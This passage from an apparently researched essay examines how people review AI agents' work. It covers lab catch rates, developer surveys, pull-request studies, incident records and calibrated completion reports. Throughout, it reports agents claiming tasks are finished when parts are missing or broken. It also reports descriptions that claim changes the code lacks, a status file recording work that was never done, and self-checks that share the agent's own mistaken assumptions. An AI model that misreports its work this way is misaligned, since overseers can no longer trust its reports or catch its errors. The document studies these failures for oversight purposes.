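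Agents also respond better to explicit errors than to silent ones, as the tests with faulty tools in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* showed. The agents in those tests noticed a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter at almost the same rate, although these errors call for quite different responses. In a further test, telling two models to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected did not help them notice wrong values more often (60.6% without the instruction, 59.6% with it). The instruction has the same weakness as a participant's request to "check" the code, since it doesn't specify what might be wrong. The causes may still be quite different in people and in models.

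### The effort of checking

Staying alert for defects is tiring, even for a reviewer who knows what to look for. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks and compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: suggestions inside the code, a chat window and structured prompts. The AI made the work faster and more accurate and reduced the immediate workload.

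They also built an index of "verification load" from traces of each person's work, such as failed attempts, time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. Stress and fatigue increased over the session, and the index statistically accounted for part of the increase. This is some evidence that checking and repairing AI output makes people stressed and tired, but it is not conclusive, because someone stuck on a hard problem will also pause, rewrite and fail, and will probably feel stressed too.

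*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports the opposite result for workload. In that experiment, using AI to understand code increased people's workload for programs of every size and at every level of experience. The proposed explanation is that people still have to understand the code, but now they also have to manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding.

The two results probably differ because the tasks did. AI removes some of the work of writing code, but when somebody needs to understand code, an AI's account of it adds to what they have to read. Reviewing an agent's finished work seems closer to the second situation. A reviewer who has been working all afternoon might well catch less than the 39% that participants caught over six short tasks, though the experiment by Fan and colleagues covered mostly a single session and can't show what happens over weeks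 of such work.

### From planted defects to misread requests

The silent defects in these experiments were smaller than the error in the lost-customers case. Each function did roughly the right job but got one rule wrong, and participants could look up the correct rule in the brief. An agent that counts cancellations has answered a different question from the one the manager meant, and the manager may not have written that question down.

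It isn't obvious which error is easier to catch. The manager has a big advantage in knowing what they wanted, whereas the participants were working from a stranger's requirements. If the report had included the definition "accounts with a cancellation date this quarter", the manager might have seen the problem at once, without knowing how to program. But the report gave only the number 420, and a manager who didn't already know the right number has nothing to compare it with.

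Participants also had little reason to care. One told the researchers that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if it mattered, and people who had to live with the billing system might have tried harder. On the other hand, participants wore eye-tracking glasses and knew that the hidden tests were incomplete, which may have made them more careful. Their functions were also short enough to read in full, unlike many changes that agents make to real projects.

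Outside programming, the experiment closest to the manager's situation is by Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. They start from a real chatbot answer about people in South Africa shopping on mobile phones. The answer said that the main drop-off came between adding an item to the cart and starting checkout, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions".

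The chatbot got 31.3% by subtracting the 36% of these visitors who had reached the checkout from the 67.3% who had put something in their cart. The result is a share of all these visitors, but a product manager could easily take it as a share of those who had put something in their cart. For that group, the drop-off was about 47%. A manager who reran the calculation would get 31.3% again, because the arithmetic was right.

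Law and colleagues built a chatbot that lets users hover over such a number to see the steps behind it, including which visitors it covers. They then ran two experiments with 90 crowdworkers each. Participants judged claims about data while seeing the steps, the program code or no explanation. In one experiment, some claims contained planted errors, and participants rated those claims as less accurate when they saw the steps than when they saw the code or no explanation. In the other, every claim was correct, and participants gave higher ratings with the steps than with no explanation. So the steps seem to have done more than make people suspicious of every claim.

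This is more encouraging than the result for comments on assertions. One difference may be that the steps came from a record of the calculation, whereas the comments were a model's description and sometimes incomplete. But rating a claim as less accurate is easier than working out what is wrong with it, and the participants were not using the number to answer a question of their own.

More information about an agent's work doesn't always help people judge it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes studies of people supervising agents that operate a computer on their behalf. With an existing agent that produced wordy logs, people missed small errors that had large effects. They could also trust a result too much if the process behind it looked reasonable. With a new interface the researchers designed to address these problems, people found errors faster and became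 more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate at judging whether the work was correct.

People do seem to intend to check an AI's work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), a study of 16 people, 69% said they double-checked an AI's calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught doing the work themselves. Double-checking by hand is a good way to find a slip in a formula, but in the example of the lost customers it would produce 420 again.

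Asking people how easily they would notice a failure may not be much use either. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who said they had experienced a particular kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than people who said they hadn't but thought it plausible. Experience may have taught the first group the signs. But people can report only the failures they know about, so that group leaves out anyone who had the same failure and missed it. A manager who had accepted the 420 would be in the second group.

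## Surveys, interviews and pull requests: who carries the review burden

Survey respondents can't report errors they never noticed, but they can describe how much checking they do and how hard it is. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents about their work in August and September 2026. About half used agents daily.

| View of agent-written code | Share of developers |
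|---|---|
| Line-by-line review can't keep up with it | 69% |
| Large changes, or changes across many files, are hard to review | 55% |
| Problems in plausible-looking code are hard to spot | 51% |
| Reviewing it is generally not challenging | 2% |

The 51% is probably lower than the true share of developers who have this problem, because developers who regularly miss such errors have little reason to think the errors are hard to spot. In the lab, people were usually confident about the solutions whose defects they had missed.

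Most of these developers still thought agents were worth using, and 83% said agents had reduced their workload. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. Both can be true because a job can take fewer hours and still be more tiring. Half also admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

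Of the developers surveyed, 65% had intervened while an agent was working because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, the most common reason for intervening. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Some people therefore catch work on the wrong task before the agent reports that it has finished, but they have to watch the agent to do it. Even so, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

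The sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site, and reached nobody who had given up on agents. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded the rest, mainly because many people had answered too fast to have read the questions. The main results went in the same direction in both recruitment channels, which is somewhat reassuring.

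### Reading code that nobody on the team wrote

Interviews help explain why review is so demanding. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft.

Several developers described a growing distance from their own code. When an agent writes a function, the developer reviewing it has to work out from the text why each part is there, instead of remembering it from having written it. One developer compared this to reading another person's handwriting. Another wanted to make a very small change, such as adjusting a font size, and spent quite a bit of time understanding the code first.

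Corrections add to the review burden. When a developer asks an agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer feels obliged to review everything again. In the earlier calculation, one repeat review after each caught error would add ten minutes to the repair, which only raises the catch rate at which review becomes worthwhile from 0.44 to about 0.47. The added time matters more when the first correction doesn't work, because a change that takes three corrections needs four full reviews, or 40 minutes of reading instead of ten.

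The developers found ways to read less of the agents' output. They gave agents small tasks, skimmed the summary of changes, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some relied on the agent most heavily in the areas they were least familiar with. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when their answers agreed.

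Many also treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do, which is risky because agents can depart from their plans. But a plan might be the best thing to check for misreadings of the task, provided the user reads it before the work starts. The manager would have learned more from a plan that said "Count the accounts with a cancellation date this quarter" than from the finished number.

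Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. Interviews with 17 people, most of them at one company, can't show how common each habit is. The developers were also using agents from mid-2025, mostly for small jobs.

### When a colleague has to approve the change

Many software projects require a second person to approve each change through a pull request. The reviewer wrote neither the code nor the agent's instructions, and often has only the changed lines and a description that the agent may also have written.

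Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined who reviews pull requests in public GitHub projects. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

It is hard to say whether that makes review weaker. Agent-written code gets less independent review than human code if the developer who ran the agent counts as its author, but more if that developer counts as a reviewer of the agent's work. More than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards about 14%, the usual rate for human-written code.

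When an agent has pursued the wrong goal, the developer who gave the instructions may be the better reviewer, because they know what they meant and a colleague would have to work it out. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed blog posts and forum threads, in which developers complained that agent-written code comes with no explanation of why it was written that way, and that nobody can supply one afterwards. Those are opinions, some from companies selling review tools, but the complaint matches what the interviewed developers described.

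#### Descriptions that don't match the code

A good pull request description should reduce the reviewer's work, while a wrong one could add to it. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions, although those pull requests may also have contained simpler changes.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between descriptions and code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their program scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. It flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%.

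| | Not flagged | Flagged as mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80.0% | 28.3% |
| Accepted, leaving out GitHub Copilot | 82.5% | 62.2% |
| Mean time to merge | 16.0 hours | 55.8 hours |
| Mean time to merge, leaving out some very slow cases | 13 hours | 34 hours |
| Reviews per request | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The second and fourth rows are recalculated from the published breakdowns by agent, and they show smaller gaps. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and projects accepted only eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". That suggests many of the flagged requests were drafts the agent never finished, which a project would turn down even if the description were accurate.

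The difference in merging time depends heavily on a few cases. Projects merged 115 of the flagged requests, but the breakdown covers only 112, which took about 34 hours on average. The other three must have waited about five weeks each. The difference also varied by agent. Flagged requests from OpenAI's Codex took far longer to merge than its other requests (38.6 hours against 5.7), while those from Copilot and Devin took less time, though projects merged very few of them.

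Gong and colleagues estimate that a mismatched pull request description wastes about 40 hours, but those hours are measured from opening to merging and include nights, weekends and other time when nobody was looking at the code. Pull requests flagged for mismatched descriptions drew fewer reviews and comments than the others, so there is no sign that people worked harder on them. They were also less likely to be accepted, even after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Mismatched descriptions are therefore probably associated with worse outcomes, though the study can't show that the descriptions caused those outcomes.

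The 1.7% is also probably an underestimate. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the program found only 55% of the clearly mismatched descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. It also can't check individual claims, so a description that is the right length and names the right files can pass even if it says something false about them. This is probably the main reason 1.7% is so far below the 37% of completion reports in the logs that contained an unfaithful claim.

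The researchers manually read 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or wholly mismatched the code. The most common fault, found in 45.4%, was that the description claimed changes the code didn't contain. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes. A reviewer can catch a false claim by looking for the promised change in the code, but may never think to look for changes the description omits.

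### Workslop

Office work has no equivalent of a pull request, so someone who receives a report or slides from a colleague has to judge whether anybody has checked them.

In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (September 2025), Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues gave the name "workslop" to bad AI output that people pass on to each other. They defined it as output that "masquerades as good work, but lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Is there an AI workslop problem?*). The article drew on an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, conducted by Stanford University's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp.

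According to BetterUp, 40% of these workers had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who receive workslop, in which case the average across all employees would be about $75 per month.

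BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. Its infographic advertises the company's "Human Transformation Platform" as the remedy, directly above the survey's method. BetterUp also reports the sample size inconsistently, giving it as 1,004 in *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*.

The question was so broad that a correct but long-winded memo could qualify. It covered work that the recipient believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low in quality or apparently low in effort, and it mentioned documents that were too long or "sounded different than normal".

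Collins's more basic objection is that the survey can't measure what AI costs unless it establishes what people would have received without it, because colleagues sent each other poor work long before AI. The survey also asked about bad AI output but not good AI output, so it can't show whether the total effect is a loss. This seems right, and it leaves little support for the dollar figures. It weakens less the claim that some people save time by making more work for their colleagues.

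A follow-up article offers better evidence for that claim because it includes the senders. In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026), Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock report that 53% of the same respondents admitted sending colleagues at least some AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. People rarely exaggerate how poor their own work is. They mostly blamed being stretched too thin, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. The article isn't a replication, since it uses the original survey. Robichaux is also BetterUp's chief executive.

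#### How checking moves to the recipient

The nearest thing to an independent check comes from Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*. They surveyed 1,534 people at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and asked what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the about 990 who answered, 63.6% wrote that the sender should have read and verified the work, and 18.9% complained that AI had moved work from the sender to them.

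The question invited complaints, but people had to think of this one themselves, so the 18.9% doesn't measure how often this happens, and the true share could be higher or lower. The answers are more useful as descriptions of what goes wrong. One respondent objected to polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another had written a document that a colleague summarised with AI, and the colleague then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

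In the case of the lost customers, suppose the manager skips a ten-minute check and sends the slide with the figure of 420 to four colleagues. If each spends five minutes working out where the number came from, together they spend 20 minutes, twice what the manager saved. The colleagues are also less likely than the manager to find the error, since none of them saw the request or the agent's log. Because the manager's name is on the slide, they may reasonably assume that the manager has checked the number.

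Some senders add a note asking the recipient to verify the content. This removes the false assurance, but 14 respondents singled it out as bad practice because it explicitly leaves all the checking to the recipient. One described it as subcontracting. A note listing the figures the sender had already checked would leave the recipient less to check, and 48 respondents asked for something like that.

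Workslop and wrong-goal work overlap less than the definition suggests, because respondents could report only work they had already recognized as poor. Nobody would have reported the slide with the 420, at least not in the month they received it.

### How much time people lose

Surveys of the time that AI saves or wastes give very different answers.

A survey by the software company Zapier found that workers spend an average of 4.5 hours a week fixing AI output, and 92% said AI made them more productive (Tech Newsday, *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*, 2026). *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the workplace-AI company Glean, found that workers credited AI with saving them roughly 11 hours a week. The report coined the word "botsitting" for the human labour that AI requires.

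The U.S. Census Bureau, which has no commercial stake in AI, reports much smaller figures. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a survey that asked recent users how many more hours their work would have taken without AI. A quarter said less than one hour, and 31% said one to two.

Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, but people are also poor at estimating how long their work takes. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up, but they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools are old now and the 19% is surely out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a problem for any survey that asks people to estimate hours they never timed.

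Even with perfect memory, a sender could estimate only the time they saved, and a recipient only the time they spent. If the manager told the Census Bureau that AI had saved an hour, that could be accurate and still leave out the colleagues' 20 minutes and the cost of a budget built on the wrong number. To get a net figure, researchers would have to follow the same piece of work from the person who delegated it to everyone who used it, and none of these surveys did.

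The surveys are good evidence that checking AI output is common, tiring and often unwelcome, and that it regularly falls on someone other than the person who saved time. They are weak evidence of how many hours it takes. They provide almost no evidence about silent defects, because respondents don't yet notice the time lost to an error nobody has found.

### Would it be better to let agents review?

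*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that agents should take over the review of routine code changes from people. That may be reasonable if people find review exhausting and often do it badly.

Monperrus starts from problems with code review that predate AI. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a study at Microsoft concluded that these reviews seldom catch deep errors in logic. Agents increase the amount of code without increasing the number of reviewers, so he argues that a company that still insists on human approval will either wait longer and longer for it or get approvals that are only a formality. He recommends having an independent agent review each change and people review only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

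The developer survey supports a good deal of this, and so do the low catch rates in the lab.

Reviewing agents, however, may misread the request in the same way as the agent that did the work. In the controlled tests, ten recent models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time, and checks that agents wrote often contained the same mistaken assumption as the solutions they tested. Monperrus concedes, in discussing security, that a model may overlook the faults it tends to produce. To catch missed defects in general, he proposes using several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree.

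How much that helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose ten pieces of work contain five slips and five misreadings, and that one reviewing agent catches 80% of slips but only 10% of misreadings, or 45% of errors overall. Three such reviewers would together catch 83% if each missed errors independently of the others. But if all three read the request in the same way, they catch nearly all the slips and no more misreadings than one reviewer does, for a total of about 55%. Their agreement would look like strong evidence and would mean very little for the errors that matter most here. (Real models don't share every misreading, so the truth presumably lies somewhere in between.)

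The same warning applies to claims about how well review tools perform. According to one account in the material that Agarwal and colleagues collected, a commercial tool found about 82% of planted bugs. Planted bugs are usually small coding mistakes, and a tool could find all of them without checking whether the program does what the customer wanted.

Human reviewers can also share an agent's misreading. A colleague who reads only the agent's description of its work will judge the code by the agent's interpretation, much as another agent would. To catch the misreading, a reviewer needs some independent knowledge of what the user meant. The manager has that knowledge, unlike a stranger who rechecks the arithmetic. An agent could have it too, if somebody had given it the firm's definition of a lost customer.

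Monperrus comes close to accepting this. He would leave some changes to people, including those whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. These changes are hard to recognise. He expects agents to flag their own uncertainty, but an agent that has misread a request usually isn't uncertain, so its work would go through with the routine changes.

He also expects developers to become "specifiers" who write requirements precisely enough for agents to act on. That could prevent many misreadings, and some of the interviewed developers already settle the requirements and design before the agent writes any code. But this still takes effort, just earlier in the job. One interviewee compared writing a clear prompt to constructing a coherent story and found it hard to do in the 15 seconds it takes to type one.

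## Code histories and incident records: how long errors go unnoticed

An error's detection delay is known only once somebody has found the error. Averages based on known errors therefore underestimate the delay, because the errors that stay hidden longest are the most likely to be missing. In the earlier cost model, this would understate both the cost of errors found late and the value of review.

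Suppose an agent at the manager's firm has delivered five faulty results by the end of June.

| Error | Time since delivery | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 days | 2 days |
| B | 110 days | 10 days |
| C | 100 days | 30 days |
| D | 90 days | Not found yet |
| E | 60 days | Not found yet |

The firm knows about errors A, B and C, which took 14 days to find on average. But D and E have already gone unnoticed for 90 and 60 days. Even if somebody found both today, the average for all five would be 38.4 days, and the true figure must be higher.

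Statisticians call D and E right-censored because their delays are known only to be at least 90 and 60 days. Survival analysis, a set of methods best known from medical trials in which some patients outlive the study, uses this partial information instead of discarding it. The share of errors still unnoticed falls to 80% after 2 days, 60% after 10 and 40% after 30. The median delay is therefore 30 days, however long D and E go unnoticed, compared with 10 days for the three errors whose delays are known exactly.

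In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed almost 649,000 lines of code that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. Among the lines that somebody later changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days. But only 24% to 38% of lines changed during at least five months of observation, depending on who or what had written them, so most lines were still unchanged when the study ended.

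Researchers can do this for lines of code because they have a complete list of the lines, but nobody has one for errors. In practice D and E wouldn't appear in the firm's records, so an analyst couldn't count them as censored. Records of coding agents' mistakes are also still too short to contain a three-year delay, because the agents came into wide use only in 2025.

### Fixes to merged code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 pull requests that coding agents had opened and popular open-source projects had merged. They checked whether a later pull request, merged within 30 days, fixed something the agent's change had introduced. Claude Opus 4.8 classified most of the possible fixes, and a person who rechecked a sample agreed with 90% of the fixes it reported.

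Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 4.5% received a verified fix. The odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones in the same projects over the same period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

The search could not have found any fix that took longer than 30 days, so the figure of a week may understate how long fixes take. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums.

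In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which a later pull request repaired a defect that an earlier one had introduced. The median gap between the two pull requests was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215, so a 30-day search would have missed more than half of these repairs. In 129 cases, the defect showed up in testing as a wrong result rather than a crash.

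The cases go back to 2021, so people probably wrote most of the faulty code, but agents seem prone to the same defects. When eleven models attempted the original tasks, they completed 60.7% on average, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the later defect. About three-quarters of their apparently successful solutions therefore failed the tests for that defect. The proportion would presumably be lower on ordinary tasks, because the original programmers and reviewers had missed these defects too. When the models were told about the defect, their average success rate was 91.2%.

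The time from merging a defect to fixing it includes the time taken to notice it and the time taken to repair it. In one case, a contributor changed how the Python testing tool Pytest recognises certain installations. The change passed review but made Pytest collect the wrong test files for some users. Users had reported the problem by day 23, and a fix followed on day 25.

Other errors may also go unnoticed for most of the time before they are fixed. Among Django bugs that developers fixed, the median time from report to repair was 5.3 days. If other projects are similar, most of an 88-day gap passes before anybody reports the defect. However, this compares two different sets of bugs, and some Django bugs took months to fix after they were reported.

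#### Who noticed, and what reviewers could have seen

At the time of merging, little distinguished the agent pull requests that would later need a fix. They had slightly shorter reviews and fewer review comments, but were otherwise nearly identical to the rest. The best clue was the number of commits (saved sets of changes). Among pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Work that takes many attempts may deserve a closer look, even if the final version passes its tests.

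In 69.6% of the verified fixes, the agent that made the original change also opened the fix. A person may have found the fault and asked the agent to repair it, so this figure doesn't show how often agents noticed their own errors.

Some quick follow-ups may also continue unfinished work rather than correct a newly discovered error. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, read 20 cases in which the agent Devin later modified its own code. In 14 of them, Devin was continuing the original job or moving on to the next item in a series. The sample is small and covers all kinds of modification, so it can't show how many of the verified fixes continued earlier work in this way.

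Researchers also disagree about whether agents' code needs more repairs than people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agent-written code in 182 projects needed corrective changes at a 46% higher rate than people's code. When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they identified corrective changes. The rate for agents was 32% lower than for people with keyword rules and 37% higher with labels from language models, but neither difference was statistically significant.

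*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found no link between agent-written pull requests and a higher risk of defects. The ratio of 1.62 is therefore best treated as a result for one set of projects in early 2025. Even a firm answer on whether agent-written pull requests carry a higher risk would not show how long the errors had gone unnoticed.

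### Problems that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers on the files in about 302,600 AI-written commits, before and after each change, to find the problems it introduced. They then searched for the same problems in the latest version of each project, instead of waiting for fixes.

Of the 464,900 problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there.

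| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The oldest group doesn't have the fewest problems left, as it should if developers kept finding and removing them at a steady pace. Perhaps most problems either disappear within three months or stay for a long time. This reading is tentative because the groups also contain different projects and versions of the AI tools.

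The 22.7% may include problems that developers noticed and left alone, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. In 89.3% of cases, the problem was a code smell, meaning something that makes code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. An unused variable is one example, and a developer can see it and reasonably leave it alone. A problem can also disappear unnoticed when somebody deletes or rewrites the file for another reason.

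Automatic checkers also detect only known patterns. They can find a variable that the program never defines, but they cannot check whether the program uses "lost" the way a manager meant it. Work on the wrong goal could therefore be common in these projects without adding to the 22.7%.

Individual histories show how widely the time to repair can vary.

| Project and AI tool | Fault | Introduced | Time until fixed |
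|---|---|---|---|
| ArchiveBox, Claude Code | Hides errors when loading a file | 2025 | Hours |
| librealsense, GitHub Copilot | Uses a constant that it never defines | 2025 | Over three weeks |
| firecrawl, Devin | Uses a variable that it never defines | 2025 | 42 days |
| crewAI-tools, Devin | Sends a web request with no time limit | December 2024 | Still there in early 2026 |

The title of the ArchiveBox fix refers to comments from what appears to be an automatic reviewer. Human maintainers fixed the faults in librealsense and firecrawl. Neither history records who first noticed the fault or when, so the times are upper limits on the detection delay. The title of the librealsense fix mentions a weekly test run, which may have revealed the problem.

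The firecrawl case most resembles a false completion report. In the title of its change, Devin said it had preserved the original handling of a setting called "cache". But in one function, the new code passed on a cache variable that didn't exist, so any program that used the function would crash, exposing the error. The missing time limit in crewAI-tools may go unnoticed for longer, since it matters only when a remote server fails to respond.

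Bugs that people fix are probably a poor sample of the bugs that exist. *PROBE* (2026) had coding agents search software for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. About 85% of the findings were valid, but at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would still be unfixed in ten years.

Maintainers mostly fixed failures that people could observe or behaviour that contradicted the software's description. The agents more often found faulty logic that made results subtly wrong. Maintainers may know about some of the unfixed bugs but not think them worth fixing. Still, the difference suggests that repair records underrepresent silent defects, and perhaps also defects that took a long time to find.

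### Silent incidents in one agent system

Code histories rarely record when somebody noticed a fault, but Wu's incident records for a personal-assistant agent do. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages, digests and analyses. It once turned an error page into a false report of a platform crisis. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation.

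The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that an expected analysis hadn't arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents.

In the 13-hour incident, the agent dealt with an alert and wrote "task complete" in a file it treated as ordinary notes. The surrounding software reserved that file for another purpose. Whenever the file contained text, the software prompted the model to answer with a short acknowledgement code, which another component removed from outgoing messages. The user therefore received no replies until somebody worked out what had happened.

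In another incident, the language model failed to write a weekly review, so a backup program filled the page with leftover headings. A status file still recorded that the model had done the work. The review looked normal enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

The 60-day incident is a less clear example of detection delay because the 60 days include time when the operator knew that something was wrong. A backup to an external drive kept failing, and Wu spent several weeks ruling out six explanations before finding the cause.

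#### Why the checks stayed green

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. Those checks could have given partial warning of two and fully caught none. Twelve of the misses involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

Another failure lasted five days because the program looked for a file in the wrong places. The tests passed throughout because their files were arranged according to the same mistaken assumption. The self-checks in the controlled tests passed for the same reason, but here the tests were part of a permanent system and kept passing every day.

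Wu estimates that detecting a silent failure takes 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. If that ratio roughly holds elsewhere, faster repairs would do little to shorten the time people rely on faulty results.

The evidence comes from one system, though, and its operator is also the paper's author. Claude helped build the system and write both the incident reports and the paper, and no independent reviewer classified the incidents. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

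Many of the 22 incidents also had little to do with an agent's account of its work. Eight involved skipped operational steps or misleading diagnostic tools, and only four were classified as cases where the system turned an error or misleading context into a false account.

The record also includes only incidents that ended, and an error that no reader could have spotted may still be running. The 70% is therefore a share of the incidents that somebody discovered, and doesn't measure how good people are at discovering them. A missing digest is also much easier to notice than a wrong number in a digest that arrives on time.

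#### Public incidents

Collections of public incidents cover more organisations but have a worse selection problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 incidents from court records, regulatory filings, press reports and similar sources. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

An incident usually reaches a court or a newspaper because it did serious harm. Small errors, silent or visible, are mostly missing from the collection, as are silent errors that nobody has traced to an AI system. The true share of silent failures could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and did not use a language model, so the figure is weak evidence about AI agents.

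### The missing figure for wrong-goal work

No known study measures how long wrong-goal work goes undetected. The median of 88 days from Patel and colleagues is probably the closest substitute, because those programmers had done what the task described but missed a problem it didn't mention. However, it measures the time until repair rather than discovery, and it combines silent defects with ones that caused errors.

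Software also has an advantage over a one-off answer because many users can notice an error. Some of pytest's users complained when it started collecting the wrong files. The count of 420 lost customers has no such group of users, so the manager may discover the mistake only when another figure contradicts it, perhaps when the finance team counts the customers who are still paying. That could happen within a week or not at all.

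## What honest uncertainty in a completion report requires

An agent that has misread a request doesn't know it, so it can report exactly what it believes and still mislead the user. An honest completion report therefore has to allow for mistakes the agent can't see, much as a surveyor gives a margin of error without knowing which measurement is off.

### The reading and the work

For a result to be right, the agent has to read the request correctly and then do the work correctly. Write R for a correct reading and W for work that is correct by that reading. Leaving aside the rare misreading that happens to give the right answer,

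P(success) = P(R) × P(W | R).

Suppose that agents read requests like the manager's correctly 70% of the time, and that 95% of the work that follows a correct reading is right. The chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%. An agent that considers only possible errors in its query and calculations will report 95%.

Passing self-checks raises only the second factor. If that factor was 0.80 before the agent added up the monthly totals, the overall chance was 0.56, and the check raised it to 0.665. Even perfect checking could not raise it above 0.70, because the checks rely on the agent's own reading of the task.

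To raise the first factor, the agent needs evidence from another source. The firm may have a written definition of a lost customer. Last quarter's board slide may show 1,490, which would make 420 look odd. Or the manager can explain what "lost" meant.

The 0.7 is hard to obtain because an agent can't find it by examining its own reasoning on one task. A firm could estimate it by asking users afterward whether the agent had answered the question they meant. A hundred answers would be enough to estimate a rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points, if the requests were similar.

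### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure for a single stated probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses this score, among others, to assess the probabilities agents give that they are justified in completing a task. It collects these probabilities through a separate prompt so that stating a doubt can't change what the agent does.

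If the true chance of success is 0.665, two possible reports score as follows.

| Stated probability | Score after success | Score after failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.304 |
| 0.665 | 0.112 | 0.442 | 0.223 |

An agent that always said 50% would score 0.25, so the confident report does worse than a shrug. In general, if the true chance is s and the agent states p, the average score is

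s(1 − s) + (p − s)².

The agent can't change the first part by choosing different words. The second part is zero only when p equals s, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse.

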